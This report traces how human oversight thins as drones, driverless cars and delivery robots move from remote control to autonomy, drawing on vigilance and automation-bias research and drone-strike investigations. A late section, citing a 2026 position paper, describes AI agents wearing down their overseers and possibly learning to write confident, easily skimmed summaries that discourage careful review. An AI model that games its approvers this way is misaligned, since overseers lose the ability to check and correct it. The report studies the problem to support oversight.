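# From remote control to autonomy: where human oversight is lost in drones, driverless cars and robots

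## Remote control, remote assistance and what counts as oversight

Human oversight of a machine means that some person can find out and change what the machine is doing, and is responsible for the result. A person who controls every movement of a distant machine from a console more or less has this oversight already. Many drones, delivery robots and robot arms began that way, and driverless taxis began with a safety driver behind the wheel. Engineers then gave more of the work to software, often trained on recordings of the people it would replace. Some of those people now advise a machine that moves by itself, some watch it, and some review records of what it did afterwards.

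Operators lost some control over the machine at each of these handovers. It is harder to establish whether anyone else gained that control. The loss is not always bad, because a tired person steering by delayed video also has accidents, and software that takes over the steering may prevent some of them.

### One delivery robot, five ways to run it

Sidewalk delivery robots are a small and fairly harmless example of the shift from remote control to autonomy. Coco Robotics launched in the Los Angeles area in 2020 with robots that people drove remotely. Its chief executive, Zach Rash, told Auto Futures that earlier companies had spent years and billions of dollars on autonomy without any major deployments. Coco chose to start deliveries with piloted robots and use the growing fleet to train an autopilot. The five arrangements below simplify that path, and a real fleet may use several of them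 on one trip.

At the start, a pilot drives the robot by hand. The pilot sees what the cameras and sensors send, with a slight delay called latency. The term also covers the delay between a command and its effect. The pilot decides every turn and can stop the robot at any moment while the connection holds.

The company then starts recording. The pilot sees, decides and stops as before, but every trip now produces a demonstration, a recording of what the robot sensed and what its operator did at each moment. Engineers can use these demonstrations to train a policy, the learned program that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Training a policy to reproduce the operator's own actions is called imitation learning. Coco's approach is broader. In *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy*, its chief AI scientist, Zhou (2025), describes a plan to train a navigation model on the fleet's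 street video and then refine it by trial and error in simulated cities.

In the next stage, the policy drives and a person watches. Buntz (2025), in *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery*, reported that remote pilots followed the camera and sensor feeds and took control at places like busy intersections and construction zones. The watcher still sees the street, or several streets at once if the company has raised the operator ratio, the number of machines for which one person on duty is responsible, but now decides only whether to step in. The watcher can still stop the robot if they notice the trouble in time, but experiments since the 1940s have found people unreliable at noticing rare trouble on a display. Each takeover, correction or answer to a question from the machine counts as an intervention. According to Zhou, Coco is developing software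 that learns from every intervention, so a good watcher's interventions gradually remove the need for a person to watch.

Once the robot needs little correction, the company can stop assigning someone to watch it. The robot drives until its software detects a situation it cannot resolve, such as a fence across a curb ramp, then waits and sends a request for help. The person sees only what arrives with the request, decides only the matter in it, and can stop only a robot that has come to their attention. Oversight therefore depends on the robot detecting that it needs help. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman says of driverless cars that frequent calls for help are a cost problem, while the safety problem is a vehicle that fails to call and is "driving confused without realizing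 it". A falling intervention rate (interventions per mile, hour or task) can therefore mean that the robot has improved or that it now misses more of its own mistakes.

In the last arrangement, the robot finishes its trips alone and staff read the logs later. They may see a great deal, and they have time to replay it and think. They can decide how the next version of the software behaves or which streets it avoids, but they cannot stop a trip that has already ended. In a press release, Coco Robotics (2026) presented its second robot, Coco 2, as "the shift from human-guided robotics to full autonomy". Yet Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reported that human workers, along with on-board sensors, still help to track congested areas for the fleet. Some people are therefore still making decisions that affect where these robots go.

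### Words for the human's part

Engineers have never agreed on what to call these arrangements. The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses "teleoperation" for everything from steering a car to monitoring it. The standards body SAE International avoids the word on the ground that the literature uses it inconsistently. From here on, this report uses "teleoperation" in the strict sense, to mean that a human directly controls a machine's movements from a distance. For vehicles, this is also called remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant human gives information or advice to a machine that continues to control its own movements.

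*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by where the human's input enters the vehicle's software. The paper divides that software into three blocks. "Sense" builds a picture of the surroundings and predicts where other road users will go, "plan" chooses a maneuver, a path and a speed, and "act" works the steering, throttle and brakes. The human is assisting if the input enters at sense or plan, and driving if it enters at act. An operator using a steering wheel could therefore be doing either. Suppose a car halts at a dark patch that might be a shadow or an obstacle, and the operator steers straight over it on the screen. The car's software could treat that input as confirmation that the patch is a shadow, and then do the driving itself.

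Advice can still be dangerous. An assistant who marks an area as drivable may lead the car to disregard an object it had already detected, and its collision avoidance may no longer be reliable there. Shi and colleagues call for continuous human monitoring in that case. A single wrong answer can also be dangerous. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that asked a remote agent whether a school bus had its signals on. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while it was loading.

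Monitoring is hard to classify. The British standards body BSI (2023), adapting a definition from the UK's Law Commission, counts a person as a remote driver if they monitor the road from beyond line of sight with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention. Under this definition, a person can be driving even if they never touch the controls. Human-factors researchers use an older, broader term, supervisory control, in which a human sets goals for one or more automated machines, watches them and steps in when needed. The concept took shape in the 1970s around undersea manipulators, which worked at depths where divers were reaching their limits. A computer of the time could take a nut off a bolt by itself but could not do the whole job, so a person gave it short tasks and monitored it.

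Military writers classify oversight by the human's place in a decision "loop". A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop can veto actions as they happen, and a human out of the loop learns of them afterwards. These terms describe decisions more than machines. With terminal guidance, software steers a drone through the last part of its flight after a human has selected the target, so that person is in the loop for target selection but may be out of it for the final approach. The human's place also depends partly on policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out an entire mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts that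 operator in the loop.

### What a level of automation measures

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked on those undersea machines, published a ten-level scale in 1978 that people still use. At level 1 the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer works out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human may or may not take. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human stops it in time. From level 7 upward it does the whole job. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job.

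The step from level 5 to level 6 moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop. An operator who is distracted and doesn't respond blocks the action at level 5 but permits it at level 6.

Cars have their own scale, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 is ordinary driving. A Level 1 system handles steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both while the driver keeps watching the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its set conditions, because it can bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state it should reach when it cannot continue safely. A Level 5 system can do the same without being limited to set conditions.

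A car's automation level can depend on whether a remote worker steers it or only sends it instructions. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the scale, gave the example of a driverless car that has to cross the center line to get around a double-parked vehicle. The car is Level 3 if someone in the operations center steers it past with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car makes the pass by itself.

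SAE International's scale deliberately leaves out how well anyone supervises. It defines the levels by the role that the design expects of each party, whatever happens on the road, so a driver who ignores the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. In 2021 Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise were both Level 2, but they monitored drivers very differently. Tesla had been checking for a hand on the steering wheel, which some owners defeated by hanging a weight on it, and had only just announced that it would use a cabin camera. Super Cruise already watched the driver's face. The older scale has the same gap, since its level 6 covers veto windows of both two minutes and half a second.

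Some critics would drop levels of autonomy altogether. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, argued in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that levels are counter-productive for designers because they draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. The panel also objected that a machine does not stay at one level for a whole mission. This criticism seems right about design, but the levels are still a handy shorthand for who is supposed to do what.

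### Five things an overseer needs

Supervision counts as meaningful oversight when a person has the information, time, competence and authority to change what the machine does, and is accountable for the outcome.

Information comes first because a human presence can easily hide a lack of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person in the loop can have too few facts or options to influence anything, for instance when the job is to push a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

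*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes human control as the capacity to make informed choices within an adequate timeframe. Coco 2 can travel at 13 miles per hour, or nearly six meters a second, on streets and bike lanes. If a remote supervisor needs two seconds to look, understand and react, the robot travels more than eleven meters in that time, and latency and braking add to the distance.

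Competence means that the overseer is trained to know what the machine can and cannot do, and is in a fit state of mind to act at that moment. Even a well-trained overseer can be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Authority means that the person's decision takes effect. Liu and Xu give the example of a diagnostic program that overrules a physician's correction, which leaves the physician without meaningful control. A car that checks a remote assistant's advice before acting on it also limits the human's authority, but may be safer as a result. Accountability means that a particular person has to answer for what happened, and knows it.

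A human overseer can lack information, time or authority while still having the others. Someone reviewing a trip's log may have very good information and plenty of time but no power over that trip. A remote pilot on a bad connection has full authority but sees only a frozen picture.

The test draws on "meaningful human control", a phrase from arms control that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in a 2013 report on British weapons. The phrase spread quickly through the United Nations debate on autonomous weapons but never acquired an agreed definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it, starting from a theory of ordinary responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The theory holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia breaks the first requirement, and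 brainwashing breaks the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then restated both requirements for the human and the machine together, treated as one decision process.

The first, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to those reasons. They borrow the logic from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and a record of good results is not enough to satisfy it. The delivery robot would have to brake if a child were about to step into its path, and not brake if no child were there, across a wide range of streets and weather. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error by looking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. They concede that the reliability required depends on the use, and that people can disagree about whose reasons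 count. For a driverless car, they name the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, which may differ from the wishes of whoever is in the car.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be active when the harm occurs. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of judgment at the time of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

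Meeting both conditions does not guarantee good behavior. A commander meets both if he knowingly launches a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war and it carries out the unlawful attack he wanted. Control in this sense shows whose act it was, but showing that a system is safe requires separate evidence.

### Oversight lost and oversight moved

It also follows that nobody has to be at the controls when the machine acts, which is the most disputed part of the account. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro hold that a human must decide to start each individual attack, close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda, a military lawyer, has argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle but doubt that this works in practice.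 They cite a former war-crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to weigh first, including the weapon's accuracy, the likely presence of civilians, its resistance to hacking, the training of its operators and the means of switching it off. Requiring a commander to assess all this does not ensure that the commander can.

So oversight can move from the operator to design, testing, or the choice of where a machine may go. A city that gives automated vehicles their own lanes deals with their trouble around cyclists without anyone watching a screen. Jones reported that Coco's robots spend roughly a week mapping sidewalks, ramps and obstacles before the company enters a new city, and a planner who rules out a bad street at that point affects every later trip. Such decisions can be made without hurry and apply to the whole fleet, but they depend on someone foreseeing the problem. A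 planner cannot respond to a particular pedestrian at a curb during a trip, as a pilot could.

Oversight can also be lost when the people who understand a system are not the ones who feel responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know their weapon's limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the important decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they are poorly trained. Tracing requires at least one person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, and here no one does, although nobody intended any misuse and everyone could point to a human in charge. The same could happen at a delivery company if its engineers relied on watchers to catch rare failures while the watchers believed the software no longer needed watching.

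Whether human oversight has moved to someone else or been lost, an outsider may see the same empty chair and hear the same assurance that the company handles safety "at the system level". To tell which has happened, one can check whether the person who is supposed to have taken over the job meets the five requirements. A test engineer who sees the failures, has weeks to study them, understands the software, can block a release and will answer for the decision has taken over real oversight, but an analyst whose reports no manager has to read has not. This check is best done before the handover, at a checkpoint where someone must review stated evidence before anyone may give the machine more autonomy or a human less control.

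## 1948 to 2010: experiments on people who monitor automated systems

A person who has just stopped driving a delivery robot still knows how it handles, what street it is on and what it was about to do. Once the software drives, that knowledge becomes outdated. The person's attention can slip within half an hour, while skill fades more slowly. Psychologists began measuring the loss of attention in the 1940s, and much of what engineers now believe about human supervisors comes from a few laboratory experiments and one five-page paper from 1983.

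### The clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his main experiment in 1948.

Mackworth's participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step every second. They had to report when it skipped a step, which happened about a dozen times in twenty to thirty minutes, so about 99 in every 100 movements needed no response. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Performance fell after the first thirty minutes and stayed low, but a break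 at that point restored it completely.

Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book about tank crews and similar teams, reports that accuracy dropped by only about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments found the same pattern with many other tasks. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

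Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. Some participants waited for a telephone call while they watched. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but after an hour a caller urged them to try harder, and they improved sharply. Others saw a second board that supposedly showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, and Mackworth warned them to expect more signals there. The warning had no effect.

People are also more likely to miss a signal when signals are rarer, so improving a machine, which makes its faults rarer, also makes each fault easier to miss. Experiments that gave people more to monitor had mixed results. In one, people who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed a fair number of signals throughout.

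Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people decide that they have perceived something. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell a signal from the background, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer needs before reporting one. In many experiments, sensitivity held steady over time while the criterion rose, perhaps because people had learned how rare the signals were. Sensitivity fell mainly in very demanding tasks, with faint signals, a fast pace or a load on memory. A supervisor who misses a fault late in a shift may therefore have noticed something odd but decided, reasonably given the machine's record, that it was nothing.

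### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the half-hour limit part of a larger argument about automation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mostly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The central argument has roughly these premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator the rest, which includes taking over when something abnormal happens.
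2. Abnormal conditions demand more skill than normal running, because something is already wrong and the usual actions may not work.
3. Operators keep that skill, and the knowledge behind it, only by using it regularly.
4. Automation takes over normal running, which is where operators used to get their practice.
5. Nobody can watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour and stay effective.

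Automation therefore leaves people the rare, hard cases and takes away the practice they need to handle them. In Bainbridge's words, the operator gets a task "which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

Studies of process operators supported the premise about skill. When experienced operators moved a plant to a new output level, they made few adjustments and the output changed smoothly, while beginners overshot and made it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become a beginner again. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether the plant's response is due to faulty equipment or a clumsy correction.

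Skilled operators also need a sense of what the process is doing at the moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get this feel. Someone who must take over suddenly has no time for that, and neither does a remote worker who answers a delivery robot's request and has to work out in a few seconds what led up to it.

Bainbridge also argued that if the owners installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a human can, a person cannot verify its decisions as they happen. At best, the person can judge whether they look acceptable. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Having the operator keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

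None of this shows that humans should have kept the controls. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought that a plant without one should not exist if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She also recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. The argument is most troubling for machines such as aircraft in flight, which a person or an automatic system must stabilize before they can stop. It applies much less to a sidewalk robot that can wait safely at a curb, provided the robot detects when it needs to wait.

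Operators also get more practice in a plant with frequent alarms than in one that rarely needs them to intervene. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants were doing well because the people monitoring them had once controlled plants manually, experience their successors would never have.

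*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that rely heavily on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but Bainbridge's ironies remained. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the idea to Bainbridge's own discipline. Human-factors engineers tend to treat variation in what people do as a liability, and try to control it through training, procedures, design and automation. The paper argues that few of these measures would work if people did not adapt. This is a useful corrective to the laboratory work, which mostly counts what people miss and rarely measures how often they keep things from going wrong.

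### Machines that work well enough to ignore

Bainbridge had asserted that operators will not properly monitor automatic equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, psychologists at the Catholic University of America, tested a similar idea in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992). They gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks. Participants kept a moving target centered with a joystick and managed fuel by pumping it between tanks. Software handled the third task, watching four gauges and correcting any that drifted out of range. The researchers told participants that the software was not fully reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

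Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5 percent) or 9 (56.25 percent). For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven that followed. People whose software varied were soon catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate of people whose software was consistent stayed low. To the researchers' surprise, it made no difference whether the consistent software missed nearly half the malfunctions or an eighth of them. For the last twenty minutes the researchers switched the software off. The group used to consistent software improved but never caught up with the other.

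Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 participants, in which the gap opened after about twenty minutes. They called the effect complacency, a word that pilots and accident investigators already used loosely. When people had only the gauges to monitor, however, they did it very well, regardless of the software's reliability. This seems at odds with Mackworth's clock experiment, where people with a single task failed. Much of the difference is probably due to the signals, since a gauge could stay out of range for up to ten seconds, while the clock's skip was over in a moment. Complacency in this sense seems to depend largely on how people divide their attention among several tasks, as a remote worker does when answering messages while watching a robot.

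More reliable software can be safer even if people monitor it less closely. In the varying condition, the software missed about 28 percent of malfunctions on average. If people caught 80 percent of those, about 6 in every 100 malfunctions still got past both. Software that caught 99 percent would let through only 1 in 100, even with nobody watching. Keeping people alert matters more when the software can fail completely, as it did in the last twenty minutes of the experiment, because catching malfunctions then depends entirely on a person who has stopped paying attention.

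A person taking over also needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is going on around them. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that works out decisions from stored knowledge, and then made the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through the problem to passively receiving the program's answers. This explanation covers a problem that the vigilance experiments do not, because a person can be awake and watching the screen without having done the thinking needed to take over.

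If passivity is the problem, leaving people part of the work should help. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation for this purpose. The evidence for them is not very solid. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* noted that few studies had systematically compared degrees of automation and that their results were somewhat mixed.

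### Are professionals any better?

Raja Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice did not cure it. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when a person follows the machine's wrong advice. They also found that experts and teams made both kinds of error, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevented them.

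Automation bias makes a human check less effective than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose a machine gets one decision in ten wrong and a reviewer misses one error in ten. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the machine's errors, only one decision in a hundred goes wrong unnoticed. But Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, points out that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming their own view is no longer independent of it. If the machine's most convincing mistakes also convince the reviewer, the true rate could be anywhere between one in a hundred and one in ten.

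Still, the laboratory results do not transfer directly to a control room. Participants in the 1992 gauge experiment had ten minutes of practice, and nobody was harmed if they missed something. They also had to catch two to seven software failures every ten minutes, far more than a remote worker would see from a machine fit for public use. Experiments like this can establish a cause because the groups differ only in how the software behaves, but they cannot predict what share of faults a trained operator will miss on the job.

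That share could be lower than in the laboratory. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then held steady for the whole session. Professionals also have alarms, colleagues and a job to lose. But their shifts are longer, the faults they watch for are rarer, and the wartime radar crews who prompted this research were also trained and motivated.

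Loss of skill is the hardest effect to study in an experiment that lasts an afternoon. The 1992 report included a separate study in which people did a task by hand for ten minutes, let software do it for ten and then took it back. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance after manual control returned, and people did better at some of their other tasks while the software handled that one. The result is reassuring about short handovers but has little bearing on someone who last drove two years ago. For that case, Bainbridge's argument relies on the general fact that unused skills decay.

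### How many machines can one person run?

In the early 2000s, robotics researchers studied how one person could supervise several robots. When a robot can work alone for a while, its operator has time to operate another. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, proposed ways to measure this. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, used "fan-out" to mean the number of robots that one person can operate at once, which is in effect an upper limit on the operator ratio.

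Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the limit from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to its best. Once the operator has dealt with the first robot, they are free until its neglect time runs out. In that period they can deal with as many other robots as there are interaction times in one neglect time. Adding the first robot back gives

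maximum number of robots = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

If a robot can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can operate ten of them. If better software extends the nine minutes to ninety-nine, the same person can operate a hundred, and each robot gets one percent of the operator's time. Each robot's share is always one divided by the number of robots, so any increase in robots per operator reduces how much anyone sees of each machine.

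Suppose a robot goes wrong without raising an alarm, and the operator checks the robots in strict rotation. On average, the operator will take about five minutes to reach the faulty robot in the fleet of ten and about fifty minutes in the fleet of a hundred.

The formula holds only if requests for help never overlap. Each robot's minute of help has to fall in a gap between the others', and at the maximum number of robots the operator has no spare minute to catch up. In practice, requests bunch together. If each of the ten robots needed help at random for a tenth of the time, then whenever one needed help there would be about a 60 percent chance that at least one of the other nine did too. Crandall and colleagues also assume that no robot's performance depends on another's. A storm or a power cut that disrupts the whole fleet could leave all the robots needing help at once, when help matters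 most.

The ratio also depends on the minimum performance a person decides to accept. A manager who tolerates worse performance gets a longer neglect time, and so a higher ratio, from the same robots. Anyone quoting a ratio should therefore give the threshold too. Crandall and colleagues also note that operators need a little time to catch up when they switch to another robot, and that its performance may keep getting worse in the meantime.

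Recent tests suggest that the formula overestimates how many robots one person can manage. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) compared its two most common versions with a study of actual operators, and both gave numbers that were too high. The paper attributes the error to the concept of neglect time, which conflates how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. The more these two times differ, the further the actual number of robots falls below the formula's limit. The dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) makes the same criticism of the older models.

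By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematics and simulation to study how the order of service and the variation in both times affect team size, and found a maximum that always equalled or exceeded the simple estimate. The two findings may be compatible, since clever scheduling can let an idealized operator handle more robots, while real operators misjudge which robot needs them. The evidence from real people should count for more in staffing decisions.

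### Wearing down the overseer

The same questions have since come up about software that has no body. AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps, often stop to ask their user's permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the people who give this permission are in Bainbridge's trap.

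According to the paper, an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, and asks for approval so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users then look for shortcuts. In research that the paper cites, experienced programmers supervising coding agents trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. They also did less of the work themselves, so they had fewer chances to maintain the knowledge they needed to review it properly.

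Mitchell and colleagues add that software may learn from careless approvals, a possibility Bainbridge did not consider because the machines of 1983 did not learn from their supervisors. Developers may use approvals to train the software. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, it can learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely. A robot that learns from its supervisor's interventions could have a similar weakness if its engineers treat every uncorrected action as a good one.

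The researchers answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers partly agree, but warn that an explanation can be wrong and can anchor the reader's judgment. A third is that well-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They respond that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that users' approval is poor evidence of alignment if users prefer fluent and agreeable answers.

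The older research makes the thesis plausible, but there is still little direct evidence for it. The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and much of the research it cites concerns people who use AI for their own work. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that does not show that a reviewer catches fewer errors after a year in the job. Reviewers might also improve as they learn how a particular agent tends to fail. An employer could test whether reviewers get better or worse by planting known errors in an agent's output and recording how many the same people catch each month.

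## 2001 to 2021: remotely flown drones and supervised weapons

For two decades after the United States began firing missiles from drones in 2001, people flew the aircraft, aimed their cameras and decided when to shoot, and some of those decisions were terrible. This history helps test whether full manual control is a safe standard for judging later machines. The experiments on automation seem to support that standard, because they suggest that people understand a situation better when they work through it themselves.

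### Who does what in a drone crew

The US Air Force's main armed drones were the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. The Air Force's *MQ-1B Predator* lists a remote crew of two: a pilot and a sensor operator who runs the cameras. An intelligence specialist usually works beside them. The crew often sits in the United States and sends commands to the aircraft by satellite.

The satellite link adds a delay that a crew can tolerate while the aircraft circles at altitude but not when it is close to the runway. The U.S. Air Force therefore splits the flight between two crews. According to its *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, a team near the battlefield handles take-off and landing, and the crew in the United States does the rest. In a story on MilitarySpot, a Reaper pilot explains that the local team controls the aircraft within line of sight, through a ground antenna, and hands over control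 above a certain altitude.

The pilot normally shares the decision to attack with others. When a drone supports troops, their commander may authorize the strike, and a military air controller passes information between that commander and the aircraft. Analysts elsewhere watch the same video as the pilot, but the person who orders the strike may never see it. A dozen people can be involved in decisions about a single drone.

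### Three and a half hours over Uruzgan

At three in the morning on February 21, 2010, a US Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack. A gunship spotted three vehicles a few miles away, driving toward the village. The team's air controller said "Those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) quotes him from a transcript in the US military's investigation file.

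The rules of engagement required evidence of hostile intent, which in practice meant weapons. The gunship's crew could not make out any, so the controller called in a Predator with a better camera. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that the gunship ran low on fuel and left at 05:34, leaving the search to the Predator's crew in Nevada.

Three minutes later, image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, reported at least one child near a vehicle. The sensor operator swore and asked where. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles. Two hours later the pilot told the controller that the screeners saw 21 military-aged men and two "possible children", although "possible" had not been in the screeners' original report. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers, and the sensor operator said about twelve years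 old. Within two minutes everyone had settled on "adolescents", and the controller remarked that a twelve-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

The passengers had no weapons, although the crew and the screeners thought they had seen some. When the crew could not find any, they suspected the men of hiding them under their clothes. The vehicles had also turned away from the village, which the Americans read as an attempt to outflank the team. The vehicles had been driving west for almost three hours and were 21 kilometers from Khod when two helicopter crews destroyed them at 08:46. The passengers were Hazaras, a minority that the Taliban had persecuted, and were traveling together in the dark for safety. US investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, and village elders counted 23.

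Major General Timothy McHale investigated the civilian deaths. Of the five requirements for meaningful oversight, the ground commander had the authority to decide and took hours to do so, but lacked information. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) states that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were going. The commander could not see them and relied on the Predator crew, who "ignored or downplayed" signs that this was not an attacking force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) describes how two command posts also failed in their job of analyzing the crew's reports.

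Competence was also weak. McHale found that people used "positive identification" to mean that someone had seen a gun, when the rules required reasonable certainty that a target was legitimate. Accountability mostly came afterwards, when the US commander in Afghanistan reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. Responsibility was still unclear even then, and the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that McHale was surprised to learn that the person overseeing the screeners was a civilian employee of a contractor, SAIC.

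The screeners had the crucial information and the commander had the authority, but no one had everything that oversight requires. The number of people involved would have been a very misleading measure of how well they were supervising the strike.

McHale concluded that the screeners' assessments could have prevented the strike if the crew had passed them on properly. Holder thinks this is probably largely right, but points out that when the controller did hear about children, the response was to ask whether they could count as fighters. Holder thinks nobody asked who these people really were because the crew's job was to find grounds for a strike, but does not accuse the crew of knowingly targeting civilians. Holder wrote the study for Article 36, which campaigns for tighter rules on weapons, and acknowledges that one case cannot show how common such behavior is. The transcript nevertheless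 supports Holder's account of this one night well, and a sharper camera would not have changed the crew's assignment.

A drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021 killed three men and seven children. This time the video reached the people who needed it, but they missed what it showed. CBS News reported that investigators found a child in the video from two minutes before launch, whom nobody had noticed at the time. The official *Fact Sheet Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021) notes that the investigators had considerable time to study the information and the people carrying out the strike did not.

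Neither case shows how often human crews make mistakes. Militaries investigate strikes that go wrong, but Holder found no comparable public record of a drone crew at work on an ordinary day. The two cases do show that having a person at the controls doesn't guarantee good oversight.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

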